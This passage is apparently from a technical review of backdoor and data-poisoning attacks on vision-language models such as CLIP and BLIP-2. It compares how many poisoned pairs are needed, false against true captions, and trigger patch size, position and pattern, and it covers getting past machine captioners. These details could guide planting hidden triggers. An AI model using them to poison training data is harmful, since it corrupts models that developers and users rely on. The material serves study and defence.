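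The flat result for 300 poisoned pairs fits the mechanism in the banana example. Adding correctly captioned pictures without the checkerboard makes the poisoned pairs less frequent, from about six per batch of 1,024 with 50,000 training pairs to about one in every ten batches with 3 million, but it does not push the patch's embedding away from the target.

But the experiment does not show that only the number of poisoned pairs matters. The 75 pairs stopped working well between a share of 0.0075% (a million training pairs) and 0.00375% (2 million), while the 300 pairs always made up at least 0.01% of the training data. Both results would also fit the explanation that the attack works whenever the share is above roughly 0.005%. To tell the two explanations apart, Carlini and Terzis would have needed to put 300 poisoned pairs into 8 million or more, but they had shrunk their dataset because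 larger ones were too expensive.

Later evidence makes a fixed minimum share less plausible. Bansal and colleagues put 1,500 poisoned pairs into datasets of 500,000, 1.5 million and 3 million pairs, and the attack's success rates were 99.7%, 98.9% and 99.9%. All of these shares are at least 0.05%, so this test has the same limitation. A more informative test used 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million. That share, 0.0025%, was low enough to weaken the attack in 2021, but here the success rate was 95.3%. If there is a minimum share, it depends on how the attacker writes the captions or how the victim trains the model.

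*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) kept the poison rate fixed and varied the size of the dataset. On both Conceptual Captions and YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, the success rate rose quickly once the number of poisoned samples was large enough and then levelled off, so the share of poisoned samples alone does not determine success. The attacks manipulate texts instead of pasting patches onto images, so the result supports the importance of the number of poisoned samples in CLIP training generally but does not give a figure for trigger patches.

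The quality of the honest captions also matters. *ToxicTextCLIP* needed more poisoned samples on YFCC, whose captions are noisier, and its single-target attack levelled off there at 35 samples per target. Carlini and Terzis had seen something similar with targeted poisoning. On a YFCC subset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded in 20% of cases, compared with 40% for three pairs on Conceptual Captions. The poisoned share was the same in both datasets, so some other difference between them must have contributed to the lower success rate on YFCC.

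The clearest evidence for a constant number of poisoned examples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

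For CLIP, the number of poisoned pairs predicts an attack's success better than their share of the dataset does, within the ranges researchers have tested. This finding is weaker than the one for language models, because no comparable experiment has kept the number of patched images fixed while the dataset grew to hundreds of millions of pairs.

### Larger and different models

Carlini and Terzis also found that larger models were easier to poison, again using the z-score. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor. With 5 million parameters, the score was 5.4 in one training run and 0.3 in another. With 30 million, it was always above 5. They suggest that a model needs enough capacity to learn the patch in addition to everything else. The largest model in this comparison is small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for larger models.

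Architecture can matter more than size. Huang and colleagues also trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which splits a picture into square tiles and processes them much as a language model processes words. It is larger than ResNet-50, but they used ten times the poison rate for the patch attack on it, 0.1% instead of 0.01%, and reached 99.8%. They had searched coarsely for the lowest rates that worked, which suggests that 0.01% was not enough for the transformer, but the true minimum could be anywhere between 0.01% and 0.1%.

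### What has been tested at the scale of current models

If an attack's success depends on the share of pairs that are poisoned, a poison rate of 0.01% in DataComp CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs means 1.28 million poisoned pairs, but 300 might be enough if it depends on their number. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 4,000, and current experiments cannot settle which is closer to the truth.

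Huang and colleagues ran the largest tests of trigger patches on models trained from scratch in these studies, using CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million image-text pairs from the web, and RedCaps, which comes from Reddit. With ResNet-50 and a poison rate of 0.01%, the attack's success rate was 100% on CC12M and 96.9% on RedCaps. The attack therefore works on datasets larger than Conceptual Captions. But they kept the poison rate constant, so the number of poisoned pairs grew with the dataset, and the results do not show whether 300 would have been enough.

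Only targeted poisoning has been tested on 400 million pairs. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing the captions, and reached a success rate of 60%. In a second test, they used 1,000 images to make Stable Diffusion's safety filter classify a chosen picture as unsafe, and succeeded in more than 90% of cases.

These results show that poisoning remains possible at this scale, even for an attacker who cannot control the captions. They provide little evidence on whether the required number of poisoned pairs stays constant as datasets grow. The dataset was about 136 times as large as Conceptual Captions, and the researchers used over 300 times as many poisoned pairs as in the three-copy attack of 2021. They did not report how well a smaller number would have worked.

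Other researchers have added backdoors to large models after their initial training. Bansal and colleagues took the CLIP model that OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs and fine-tuned it for five epochs on 500,000 pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. The attack success rate reached 94.6%, and clean accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 58.4%. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) used the same numbers of clean and poisoned pairs to backdoor two CLIP transformers, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14, and then tested repair methods on them.

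Fine-tuning experiments show that a well-trained model can still acquire a backdoor, but we can't infer from them how many poisoned pairs an attacker would need in the original training data. The 1,500 pairs made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning data, and no clean training followed that might have weakened their effect.

The number of epochs also makes it hard to extrapolate. Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs, so their model trained on each poisoned pair 30 times. If a developer goes through a dataset of billions of pairs only once, 300 poisoned pairs provide 300 training examples instead of 9,000.

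### False captions compared with true ones

All of these patch attacks used false captions. To test a clean-label attack, Bansal and colleagues pasted the patch onto 1,500 pictures whose captions already contained the word "banana" and left the captions unchanged. Huang and colleagues did the same on several datasets. The table gives each attack success rate with its poison rate.

| Study and image encoder | Dataset | False captions | True captions |
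|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Conceptual Captions | 99.9% at 0.05% | 83.6% at 0.05% |
| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Conceptual Captions | 100% at 0.01% | 95.0% at 0.07% |
| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | CC12M | 100% at 0.01% | 91.5% at 0.07% |
| Huang and colleagues, ResNet-50 | RedCaps | 96.9% at 0.01% | 94.9% at 0.07% |
| Huang and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | Conceptual Captions | 99.8% at 0.1% | 19.0% at 0.07% |

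Attacks with false captions had higher success rates in every row. In the three middle rows, the attacks with true captions did worse despite using seven times as many poisoned pairs. Only Bansal and colleagues compared equal numbers of poisoned pairs, and in that comparison the success rate was 16 percentage points higher with false captions.

With ViT-B/16, the attack with true captions failed on four out of five triggered pictures. The poison rates in that row differ, but 0.07% instead of 0.1% is unlikely to explain a drop in success from 99.8% to 19%. This result comes from one model trained on a small dataset, so it does not show that transformers resist such attacks in general.

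True captions also limit the size of the attack. An attacker can put a false caption about bananas on any photograph, but a clean-label attack needs pictures that match such captions.

### Why a true caption teaches the patch less

In the toy calculation for the banana example, the pull of a picture towards its own caption was (1 − p₊)/τ, where p₊ is the caption's probability and τ is the temperature, set to 0.1. The pull therefore weakened as p₊ rose. For the patched dog with the banana caption, it started at 9.04.

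Suppose the attacker instead patches a real photograph of a banana and keeps its true caption. If the model recognises bananas as well as it recognised dogs, the picture has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to the other three. Then p₊ is 0.711 and the pull is 2.9, about a third as strong as with the false caption.

The difference grows as the model gets better at its ordinary task. Suppose training raises the similarity between pictures and their correct captions from 0.3 to 0.5 before the model has learned anything about the patch. For the real banana, p₊ rises to 0.948 and the pull falls to 0.5. For the patched dog, the dog caption gets almost all the probability, so p₊ falls to 0.017 and the pull rises to 9.8. The false caption's pull is now almost 19 times as strong as the true caption's.

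In the clean-label attack, the patch also shares this weaker training signal with the banana. Every poisoned picture contains both, and thousands of correctly captioned pairs may teach the model what bananas look like. The model can then lower the loss by relying on the fruit alone. With false captions, the poisoned pictures have only the patch in common.

In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) also argue that when an image classifier is trained on correctly labelled pictures, the trigger has to compete with what each picture really shows. They show that a better trigger can overcome much of this disadvantage. They spread a faint pattern over the whole picture instead of using a small patch, and designed it to differ as much as possible from the way natural images vary. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures, adding this pattern to 20 correctly labelled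 pictures produced an attack success rate of 95.7%. On a set of ImageNet pictures, they needed 520 pictures, or 0.4% of the data, for a rate above 83%. They did not test CLIP.

### Captions that are only slightly wrong

The experiments compare captions that fit the picture with captions unrelated to it. They do not test the cases in between, such as a photograph of a lemon with a caption about a banana. The toy calculation gives some idea of what to expect in those cases.

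Suppose the lemon picture has a similarity of 0.5 to a correct lemon caption, 0.3 to the banana caption, and 0.1 each to a car caption and a church caption. With all four in the batch, the banana caption gets a probability of 0.116 and the pull is 8.8, almost as strong as for the dog. If a dog caption with a similarity of 0.1 replaces the lemon caption, the banana caption becomes the best match. Its probability rises to 0.711 and the pull falls to 2.9, the same as for a real banana at the start.

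By this reasoning, a slightly wrong caption teaches the model the patch well only when the batch happens to contain a caption that fits the picture better, which is more likely in a larger batch. A completely wrong caption depends less on which captions are in the batch, because many of them are likely to fit the picture at least as well.

### A backdoor from honest captions

Web data can also contain accidental backdoors. While searching Conceptual Captions for suspicious pairs, Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, about 0.03% of the dataset, all with the same caption. They suspected that the cake had become a trigger for its caption and used optimisation to recover trigger patterns from two trained models. When they attached these patterns to ImageNet pictures, 92.4% matched the cake caption in their own model and 98.9% in a public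 model trained on CC12M.

The method might have found adversarial patterns that would work without any backdoor. To check this, the researchers repeated the procedure twice with "great white shark" as the target, and the patterns succeeded in only 45.4% and 13.1% of cases. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the search for the cake trigger started from a picture of the cake, while the shark searches started from random values. Still, the cake is a plausible example of how several hundred nearly identical pairs can create a strong trigger even when no caption is false.

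### The cost of a false caption

False captions make an attack stronger but also easier for people and automated detectors to notice. The attack is harder to notice in web datasets because they are large and contain many captions that are wrong by accident.

Some accidental caption errors are systematic. Huang and colleagues found placeholder images in Conceptual Captions, with a message that the picture was no longer available, that still had their original captions. If 1% of the 3 million unpoisoned captions were wrong, there would be 30,000 accidental mismatches, or 100 for every poisoned pair in an attack that used 300. A mismatch is therefore a reason to suspect an attack, but not proof of one.

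Machine-written captions threaten the attack more directly. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, surveyed 13 text-to-image models. They found no information about the training captions for three, but every other model since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 had learned from captions written by another model. They argue that ordinary dirty-label attacks fail in such systems because the captioning model replaces the attacker's false captions. Replacing true captions does not weaken an attack in this way.

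The protection depends on the captioning model describing the picture correctly. Wu and colleagues made hardly visible changes to pictures that caused captioning models to describe them as something else. This worked in over 70% of cases on each of three open captioning models, and in over 73% on commercial services from Google and Microsoft. When the attack succeeds, the developer's own system supplies the false caption, so the attacker does not need to write one.

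Wu and colleagues trained three picture generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX, on the resulting pairs, and the attacks on particular words succeeded in 94% to 99% of cases. For example, a request for a cow produced sunflowers. The pairs worked better as poison than ordinary pictures with false captions. These attacks changed a word's meaning for every user and did not use a trigger patch, so the success rates do not apply to backdoors in CLIP.

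Simple changes to the pictures before captioning stopped most of these attacks, but Wu and colleagues could adapt the attack so that it still worked. A stronger cleaning method worked better but made the captions for the training data less accurate.

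## The size, place and look of the patch

The patch in the banana example was a 16×16 pixel checkerboard in the upper left corner. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis also tried other sizes and positions, and later researchers varied the colour and pattern. A 4×4 patch was enough to affect a CLIP model, and patches larger than 16×16 were not clearly more effective. The best position depended on how many poisoned pairs the attacker had.

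### Stamping a patch onto a picture

Huang and colleagues write the stamping step as

x′ = m ⊙ Δ + (1 − m) ⊙ x

Here x is the original picture, x′ is the picture with the trigger, and Δ is the trigger pattern, stored as an image of the same size as x. The mask m has one value per pixel, which sets how strongly the pattern shows there. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The pattern replaces the picture where m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. For a 16×16 patch on a 224×224 picture, m is 1 at 256 positions and 0 at the other 49,920.

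A mask value m between 0 and 1 mixes the trigger pattern with the original image. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, the pattern is black (0) there, and m is 0.2. The new brightness is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 200 = 160. A blended trigger uses a mask value like this across the whole image.

The area of a square patch grows with the square of its side, so even a patch that looks fairly large covers little of the picture.

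| Side of the patch | Pixels covered | Share of a 224×224 picture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.008% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 256 | 0.51% |
| 20 | 400 | 0.80% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2.04% |

### How small a patch can be

Carlini and Terzis trained eight CLIP models for each patch size, with 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million, and measured the backdoor z-score. Patches of 2×2 pixels did not work. The attack began to succeed at 4×4, and the score was significantly higher at 16×16. Larger patches did not do significantly better, and 32×32 may have been slightly worse.

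All of these backdoors were probably weak. In a separate experiment with 75 poisoned pairs, a 16×16 patch in a fixed corner gave a z-score of about 2.5. With the standard deviation of 0.136 from the earlier calculation, that corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.44 between triggered pictures, compared with 0.78 in the model with 300 poisoned pairs. Even that model gave only half of the triggered pictures the target label. A 4×4 patch that "succeeds" here therefore makes triggered pictures measurably more similar to the model, but it may rarely change their label.

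In *TrojVLM*, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured a backdoor's success rate directly in BLIP-2, a model that writes captions and answers questions. They poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning examples so that the model added a chosen phrase to its output when the picture carried the patch, and they tried four patch sizes.

| Side of the patch | Share of the picture | Success on captions | Success on answers |
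|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 66.4% | 60.2% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 83.1% | 79.0% |
| 20 | 0.80% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| 30 | 1.79% | 100% | 99.5% |

Size mattered less in a second attack on BLIP-2, called VLOOD. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested patches of 15, 20, 25 and 30 pixels in six positions, and the success rate stayed between 97.2% and 100% in all 24 combinations. Across the six positions, the average rate rose from 98.5% for the smallest patch to 99.9% for the largest. In a separate test, a 10×10 patch reached 99.7% and a 15×15 patch 96.8%, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

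TrojVLM and VLOOD differ most with a 10×10 patch, where TrojVLM reached 83.1% on captions from the same dataset. VLOOD poisoned half of its training data, compared with a tenth for TrojVLM, and this higher poison rate may have made up for the small patch. The attacks also use different loss functions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the poison rate.

An older kind of question-answering model needed larger patches. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) attacked models that received each picture as descriptions of 36 regions, produced by a separate object detector that the attacker could not change. The trigger had two parts, a patch in the centre of the picture and the word "consider" at the start of the question, and the model was meant to answer "wallet" only when both were present. The researchers poisoned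 1% of the data and trained eight models for each patch size. They measured patch size as a percentage of the picture's shorter side, so the range from 5% to 20% would be about 11 to 45 pixels on a 224×224 picture.

| Side of the patch, as a share of the shorter side | Plain magenta patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64.8% | 79.9% |
| 7.5% | 75.3% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 78.5% | 98.3% |
| 15% | 85.0% | 99.1% |
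| 20% | 89.1% | 98.8% |

For the optimised patch, Walmer and colleagues adjusted the pixels until the detector recognised the patch as purple flowers.

The success rates for the magenta patch overstate its effect, because the models partly ignored the patch and responded to the word alone. After training with the smallest magenta patch, the word "consider" without the patch produced the answer "wallet" for 41.5% of questions. After training with the largest, it did so for 9.7%. When the researchers used the magenta patch as the only trigger, sized at 10% of the image's shorter side, the success rate was 61.2%.

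Small triggers can also work outside image-text models. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, trained a small network to drive a simulated car by imitating recorded driving. They put a 3×3 red patch on 96×96 frames, covering 0.1% of the area, the equivalent of a 7×7 patch on a 224×224 picture. They added it to 5% of the frames in which the recorded driver accelerated, or 2.3% of all frames, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The trained network accelerated on 96.5% of frames with the patch, compared with 30.8% without a trigger. It had only five possible actions, so the task was much simpler than CLIP's.

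### What a larger patch gains and costs

A larger patch most likely helps because more of its signal survives the processing that follows. Resizing is the first step where the signal can be lost. If software shrinks a picture from 1,000×1,000 pixels to 224×224, a 16×16 patch ends up less than 4 pixels wide, and its black and white squares may blur into grey.

The image encoder then reduces the picture further. ResNet-50, the encoder in the CLIP size experiment, turns a 224×224 picture into a 56×56 grid before its main layers, so each grid position covers a block of 4×4 pixels. A 2×2 patch fills a quarter of one block, and a 4×4 patch can fill a whole one. The attack began to work at that size, but Carlini and Terzis did not test whether filling a block was the reason, and the match could be a coincidence.

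Another possible reason is that very small patterns are common. A 2×2 arrangement of light and dark pixels must occur by chance in many photographs, and the correct captions of those photographs would weaken the pattern's association with the target. Nobody tested this in the size experiments either.

Walmer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the detector can fail to pass on a patch's signal. They inspected the detector's output and found that plain patches often produced no detected region or inconsistent ones. For example, the detector sometimes labelled a magenta patch as a lit screen. In another case, it found nothing around the patch and the backdoor did not activate. The optimised patch produced clear and consistent detections, and it worked better at 7.5% of the image's shorter side than the magenta patch did at 20%. Size therefore seems to matter mainly because it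 helps the signal get through the detector, and a better pattern can do the same in a smaller patch.

In TrojVLM, the trigger's signal did get through the encoder. Lyu and colleagues kept only the 1% of image tokens (the encoder's descriptions of small regions) that contained the trigger and set the rest to zero. The model still usually wrote the attacker's phrase.

One drawback of a larger patch is that people notice it more easily. Walmer and colleagues mention this trade-off, but they measure only how well the patch works, not how often a person would spot it.

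A larger patch also hides more of the picture, but this did not visibly harm captions at the sizes tested in TrojVLM. Lyu and colleagues removed the attacker's phrase from the captions of triggered pictures and scored the rest with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. The score was 106.2 with a 5×5 patch and 115.0 with a 30×30 patch, while a model without a backdoor scored 113.5 on ordinary pictures. In VLOOD, captions were not noticeably worse with patches in the centre, where they are most likely to cover something important, than with patches in the corners. Hidden content is therefore a weak explanation for CLIP's possible decline at 32×32, which may only be noise.

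### Where to put the patch

Carlini and Terzis trained 80 CLIP models to compare patches in a fixed corner with patches at random positions. They tested both placements at five poison rates, with eight models for each combination. They expected the fixed corner to work better because the model would only have to learn the pattern in one place.

With 75 poisoned pairs, a patch in a fixed corner did better, as expected, with a z-score of 2.5 compared with almost zero for a randomly placed one. (The size experiment also used 75 pairs, so its patches were presumably in a fixed corner too.) Adding more pairs helped the fixed patch only slightly but helped the random one a great deal. Random placement was better above about 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the data, and the fixed corner was better below that.

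They call the improvement for random placement "orders of magnitude", which makes sense only if the starting value was near zero, because the similarity of two pictures cannot exceed 1 and a z-score on this scale therefore cannot exceed (1 − 0.1) / 0.136, or about 6.6.

With enough examples, random placement also made the response equally strong wherever the patch appeared at test time, whereas a model that had learned the patch in one corner responded less when it appeared elsewhere. One plausible reason is that the position and surrounding picture change from one randomly placed example to the next, so the pattern itself is the only reliable cue. This would explain both the slow start and the better result later, but the experiment did not test it.

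In 2023, Bansal and colleagues used different training settings and achieved a high success rate with 75 pairs whose patches were randomly placed, so the crossover at 300 pairs is not a general rule.

In Walmer and colleagues' question-answering models, placing the plain magenta patch at random instead of in the centre lowered its success rate from 78.5% to 71.4%, even with 1% of the data poisoned. The optimised patch had almost the same success rate in the centre (98.3%) as in random positions (98.5%).

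The patch's position made little difference in BLIP-2. In TrojVLM, the success rate on captions was between 97.9% and 99.9% for the four corners, the centre and random placement. On question answering, random placement was the weakest at 94.5%, while every fixed position reached at least 97.6%. VLOOD's results suggest that a larger patch removes the remaining difference. At 15 pixels, random placement reached 97.2% and the fixed positions between 98.3% and 99.5%, but at 30 pixels all six placements were within 0.2 points.

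An attacker who sticks a real object in front of a camera cannot control exactly where it appears in the picture, and its apparent size, angle and lighting also vary. The yellow Post-it note that Gu and colleagues photographed on a stop sign in 2017 still worked, but that test used a single photograph and a traffic-sign detector. The size experiments described here pasted patches into image files, so they do not show how large a printed patch must be or from what distance it would still work.

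### Colours, patterns and triggers that cover the whole picture

Walmer and colleagues found that the colour of a plain patch made a modest difference, with success rates for five colours ranging from 69.3% for green to 80.1% for yellow. Plain colours averaged 74.4%, compared with 68.7% for small photographic cut-outs of objects such as a helmet or a clock, and 91.6% for five optimised patches. A natural-looking object is apparently a poor trigger for such a model unless the detector reliably recognises it.

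In TrojVLM, black, white and red squares of 20×20 pixels all worked, and so did three patterns of random noise of the same size, the faintest barely visible. Kalra and colleagues found a larger difference with 3×3 patches, where red gave the attacker control in 96.5% of cases and noise in 80.4%. Contrast may matter more when the patch is tiny, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

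Triggers that change the whole picture are harder to see, but in CLIP they needed more poisoned pairs. Huang and colleagues compared the 16×16 checkerboard with five of them:

- a faint Hello Kitty picture blended over the image
- a regular wave pattern
- a photo filter called Nashville, which shifts the colours
- WaNet, which warps the image slightly
- BLTO, which uses an image generator to produce the trigger

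| Trigger | Poison rate, ResNet-50 | Success, ResNet-50 | Success, ViT-B/16 (all at 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 0.01% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BLTO | 0.1% | 98.3% | 13.2% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Nashville filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 41.4% |
| Blended picture | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| Wave pattern | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |

With ResNet-50, the other triggers did worse than the patch even at ten times its poison rate. The factor of ten is approximate because Huang and colleagues took the patch's rate from the 2021 study instead of searching for the lowest rate that worked, and they searched only coarsely for the other triggers' rates.

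With the vision transformer, every trigger had the same poison rate, so this test did not measure whether any trigger needs fewer poisoned pairs. The patch still had the highest success rate, with the blended picture close behind. The three triggers that did well on this encoder (the patch, the blended picture and the wave pattern) add the same pattern to every picture. The changes made by filters and warping depend on the picture, which could make them harder to learn. But this division does not hold for ResNet-50, where BLTO came second and the wave pattern last. The BLTO result for the transformer is also weak evidence, because that model's clean accuracy was only 6.4%, compared with about 15% for the others.

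### Trading size against the number of poisoned pairs

An attacker might try to make up for having few poisoned pairs by using a larger patch, or for a small patch by adding more pairs. Walmer and colleagues have the best data on this trade-off. With 1% of the data poisoned, their magenta patch had a success rate of 78.5% when scaled to 10% of the shorter side of the image.

| Change from that starting point | Success rate |
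|---|---|
| Half the side length | 64.8% |
| A tenth of the poison rate | 66.7% |
| Double the side length | 89.1% |
| Ten times the poison rate | 87.1% |

Doubling the side length of this patch therefore raised the success rate about as much as poisoning ten times as much data. For the optimised patch, halving the side length reduced the success rate more (to 79.9%) than cutting the poison rate to a tenth did (to 91.1%).

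TrojVLM was also more sensitive to patch size than to poison rate. Shrinking the patch from 20×20 to 10×10 lowered the success rate on captions by 15 percentage points, while halving the poison rate from 10% to 5% lowered it by less than one. In VLOOD, Lyu and colleagues reached 99.9% success with every amount of training data they tried from 1,000 to 5,000 samples, so they found no shortage of poisoned examples that a larger patch could have made up for.

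These exchange rates do not carry over to CLIP training on web data. The question-answering and captioning experiments used poison rates from 0.1% to about 50%, while the CLIP attacks work at 0.01% or less, where each additional poisoned pair may matter much more.

None of the four studies varied size and number together. Each changed one of them while keeping the other fixed.

| Study | Where it varied the size | Where it varied the amount of poisoned data |
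|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 75 pairs among 3 million | 16×16 patch |
| TrojVLM | 10% poisoned | 20×20 patch |
| VLOOD | 3,000 poisoned examples | 20×20 patch |
| Walmer and colleagues | 1% poisoned | 10% of the shorter side |

For CLIP, this leaves open how the effect of patch size depends on the number of poisoned pairs. A 2×2 patch failed with 75 poisoned pairs but might work with 1,500. A 4×4 patch was weaker than a 16×16 one, and the curve doesn't show how many extra pairs would close the gap, or whether any number would. The levelling-off above 16×16 might also look different with more pairs.

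The curve also comes from a single type of encoder, ResNet-50. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224×224 picture into 196 tiles of 16×16 pixels, so a 16×16 patch in the corner fills exactly one tile, while the same patch in a random position can overlap four. Size and position could therefore interact in a transformer in a way that the ResNet-50 experiments would not show.

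## Backdoors in models that write captions and answers

A CLIP backdoor changes which of the user's class descriptions best matches a picture. A model that writes captions or answers composes them word by word, and when it trains on false captions, it learns to reproduce their wording. An attacker can therefore make it write a threat, name the wrong animal or add a web address to an otherwise accurate description.

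Researchers have reported success rates above 95% for some of these attacks. However, most of their experiments poisoned at least 5% of a small training set, and in several the attacker also controlled training.

### The loss on each next word

A caption-writing model receives a picture, usually with a prompt such as "a photo of", and the words it has written so far. It then gives a probability to every token that could come next (a token is a word or part of a word). Training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training caption. For a picture I, a prompt T and a caption O with N tokens o₁, …, o_N, the loss is

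ℓ(I, T, O) = −(1/N) · Σᵢ log P(oᵢ | o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, I, T)

For TrojVLM, Lyu and colleagues add the average loss on clean examples to the average loss on poisoned ones:

L = (1/|D|) · Σ ℓ(I, T, O) + (1/|D′|) · Σ ℓ(I ⊕ b, T, O′)

The first sum is over the clean examples D, and the second is over the poisoned examples D′, in which the picture contains the patch b and O′ is the altered caption.

Read literally, this formula gives the poisoned and clean examples equal total weight. If 10% of the examples are poisoned, each poisoned example counts nine times as much as a clean one. Only an attacker who controls the training could set that weighting. But Lyu and colleagues may have separated the two terms only to make the formula clearer.

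During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier words of the training caption, even if it would have written different words itself. If the caption is "you are under attack", it has to predict "under" after "you are". The strength of the push towards the correct token is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model currently gives that token. The pull in contrastive training has the same form, except that p is then the probability of a caption among all the captions in the batch, rather than of a token among the whole vocabulary.

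### One picture, three false captions

Suppose a picture of a dog contains the trigger patch, and its true caption is "a brown dog runs on the beach". One study from 2022 and two from 2024 altered captions to different degrees. The table shows each method applied to this picture, with illustrative losses for a model that has not yet learned the patch.

| Change | Caption in the training data | Loss |
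|---|---|---|
| None | a brown dog runs on the beach | 0.69 |
| One object's name swapped | a brown cat runs on the beach | 1.25 |
| A word inserted | a brown dog banana runs on the beach | 2.05 |
| Whole caption replaced | you are under attack | 4.20 |

The model gives each word of the true caption a probability of 0.5, so each contributes −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. It gives "cat" a probability of 0.01, which contributes 4.61 and raises the average over the seven words to 1.25. In the third caption, "banana" has a probability of 0.0001, and "runs" drops to 0.05 because it now follows "banana". In the last caption, the four words have probabilities of 0.001, 0.2, 0.005 and 0.05.

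The replaced caption has the highest loss, but it should be the easiest to learn. Every poisoned picture has the same caption, so the model has to learn only one response to the trigger. Once it has written "you", the words already written help it predict the rest.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*, used this sentence as the caption for 30% of their training pictures. They attacked Show-Attend-and-Tell, an older captioning model, and tested two triggers, a white patch and faint noise over the objects in the picture. The patch succeeded on 90.8% of triggered pictures from Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 captioned photographs, and on 96.0% from the larger Flickr30k. The noise succeeded on 94.6% and 97.6%, but the model also wrote the attacker's sentence for 4.9% and 2.4% of ordinary pictures. A user would soon notice if one ordinary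 photograph in 20 got a threat as its caption.

### Swapping one object's name

The swapped caption reads like a normal sentence, and only one of its seven words is wrong. Fan, Li and colleagues chose this kind of change in *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning* (2024) because identical strange captions in a training set are easy to notice. In their example, the model describes a stop sign as a right-turn sign.

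Teaching a model a single wrong word is harder. The model has to learn that the trigger changes "dog" to "cat" and nothing else, but the caption does not show which part of the picture "cat" refers to. If the model connects the word with a cloud in the background, it will mention cats whenever it describes clouds. Fan and colleagues tried five earlier attack methods on this task with 5% of the data poisoned, and none succeeded more than 8.7% of the time. The method from *BadNets* succeeded only 0.65% of the time and also badly damaged the captions of ordinary pictures.

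Their own attack placed a faint 16×16 square on the object itself. They also kept the unaltered picture and caption in the training data, so the model could learn from the difference between the two versions. With 5% of the data poisoned (2.1% on COCO, a larger captioning dataset), the success rate was between 81.2% and 89.5%. The position of the trigger mattered far more than in BLIP-2. In one comparison, the success rate was 85.7% with the trigger in the centre of the object and 45.8% with it in the top left corner of the box around the object.

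These rates count every caption that contains the target word, so "A dog and a cat run on the beach" would count as a success even though the model still recognised the dog. The attack also made captions for ordinary pictures somewhat worse. For one model, the BLEU-4 score, which measures how many four-word sequences match human captions, fell from 0.366 to 0.332.

### Inserting a phrase into a true caption

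TrojVLM keeps the true caption and inserts the attacker's text at a random position. Lyu and colleagues tested a single word ("banana"), a web address and the sentence "i have successfully attacked this model, lol".

The attack on BLIP-2 trained only the model's projector, which the paper calls the adaptor. The adaptor condenses the image encoder's output into 32 tokens that the language model can use. In the banana example, the image encoder learned to respond to the patch, but here it stays fixed, so its ordinary output must already contain enough information about the patch. The adaptor learns to turn that information into a signal that makes the language model write the phrase.

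With 10% of the examples poisoned, the attack succeeded on 97.6% to 98.8% of triggered pictures from Flickr8k, 99.2% to 99.6% from Flickr30k, and 98.5% to 99.7% from COCO, depending on the inserted text. The table gives the results for the inserted sentence. Caption quality is the CIDEr score, again calculated without the attacker's sentence for triggered pictures.

| Dataset | Success rate | Quality, clean model | Quality, backdoored model, ordinary pictures | Quality, backdoored model, triggered pictures |
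|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 97.9% | 113.5 | 114.7 | 114.3 |
| Flickr30k | 99.6% | 95.1 | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| COCO | 99.7% | 134.7 | 135.8 | 136.8 |

The backdoored models scored slightly higher than the clean ones, perhaps because they had an extra round of training. The scores for triggered pictures show that the rest of the caption stayed accurate, but anyone who read the full caption would see the inserted sentence.

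The attack succeeded 97.5% to 99.7% of the time on two question-answering datasets. It also worked on two related models, MiniGPT-4 (95.9% to 98.0%) and InstructBLIP (95.6% to 98.6%).

### Why plain training damages the rest of the sentence

When a model has written "a brown dog banana", it has to continue from a sequence that hardly ever occurs in ordinary language. The next-word loss trains it to write "runs" after "banana", a connection the language model did not learn from its original training text. Lyu and colleagues argue that this disrupts the connections between words, and that small fine-tuning sets are not enough to preserve them. TrojVLM keeps the language model's weights fixed, so the damage must come through the adaptor. Presumably the adaptor's 32 tokens describe the picture less accurately when they also have to make an unnatural sentence likely.

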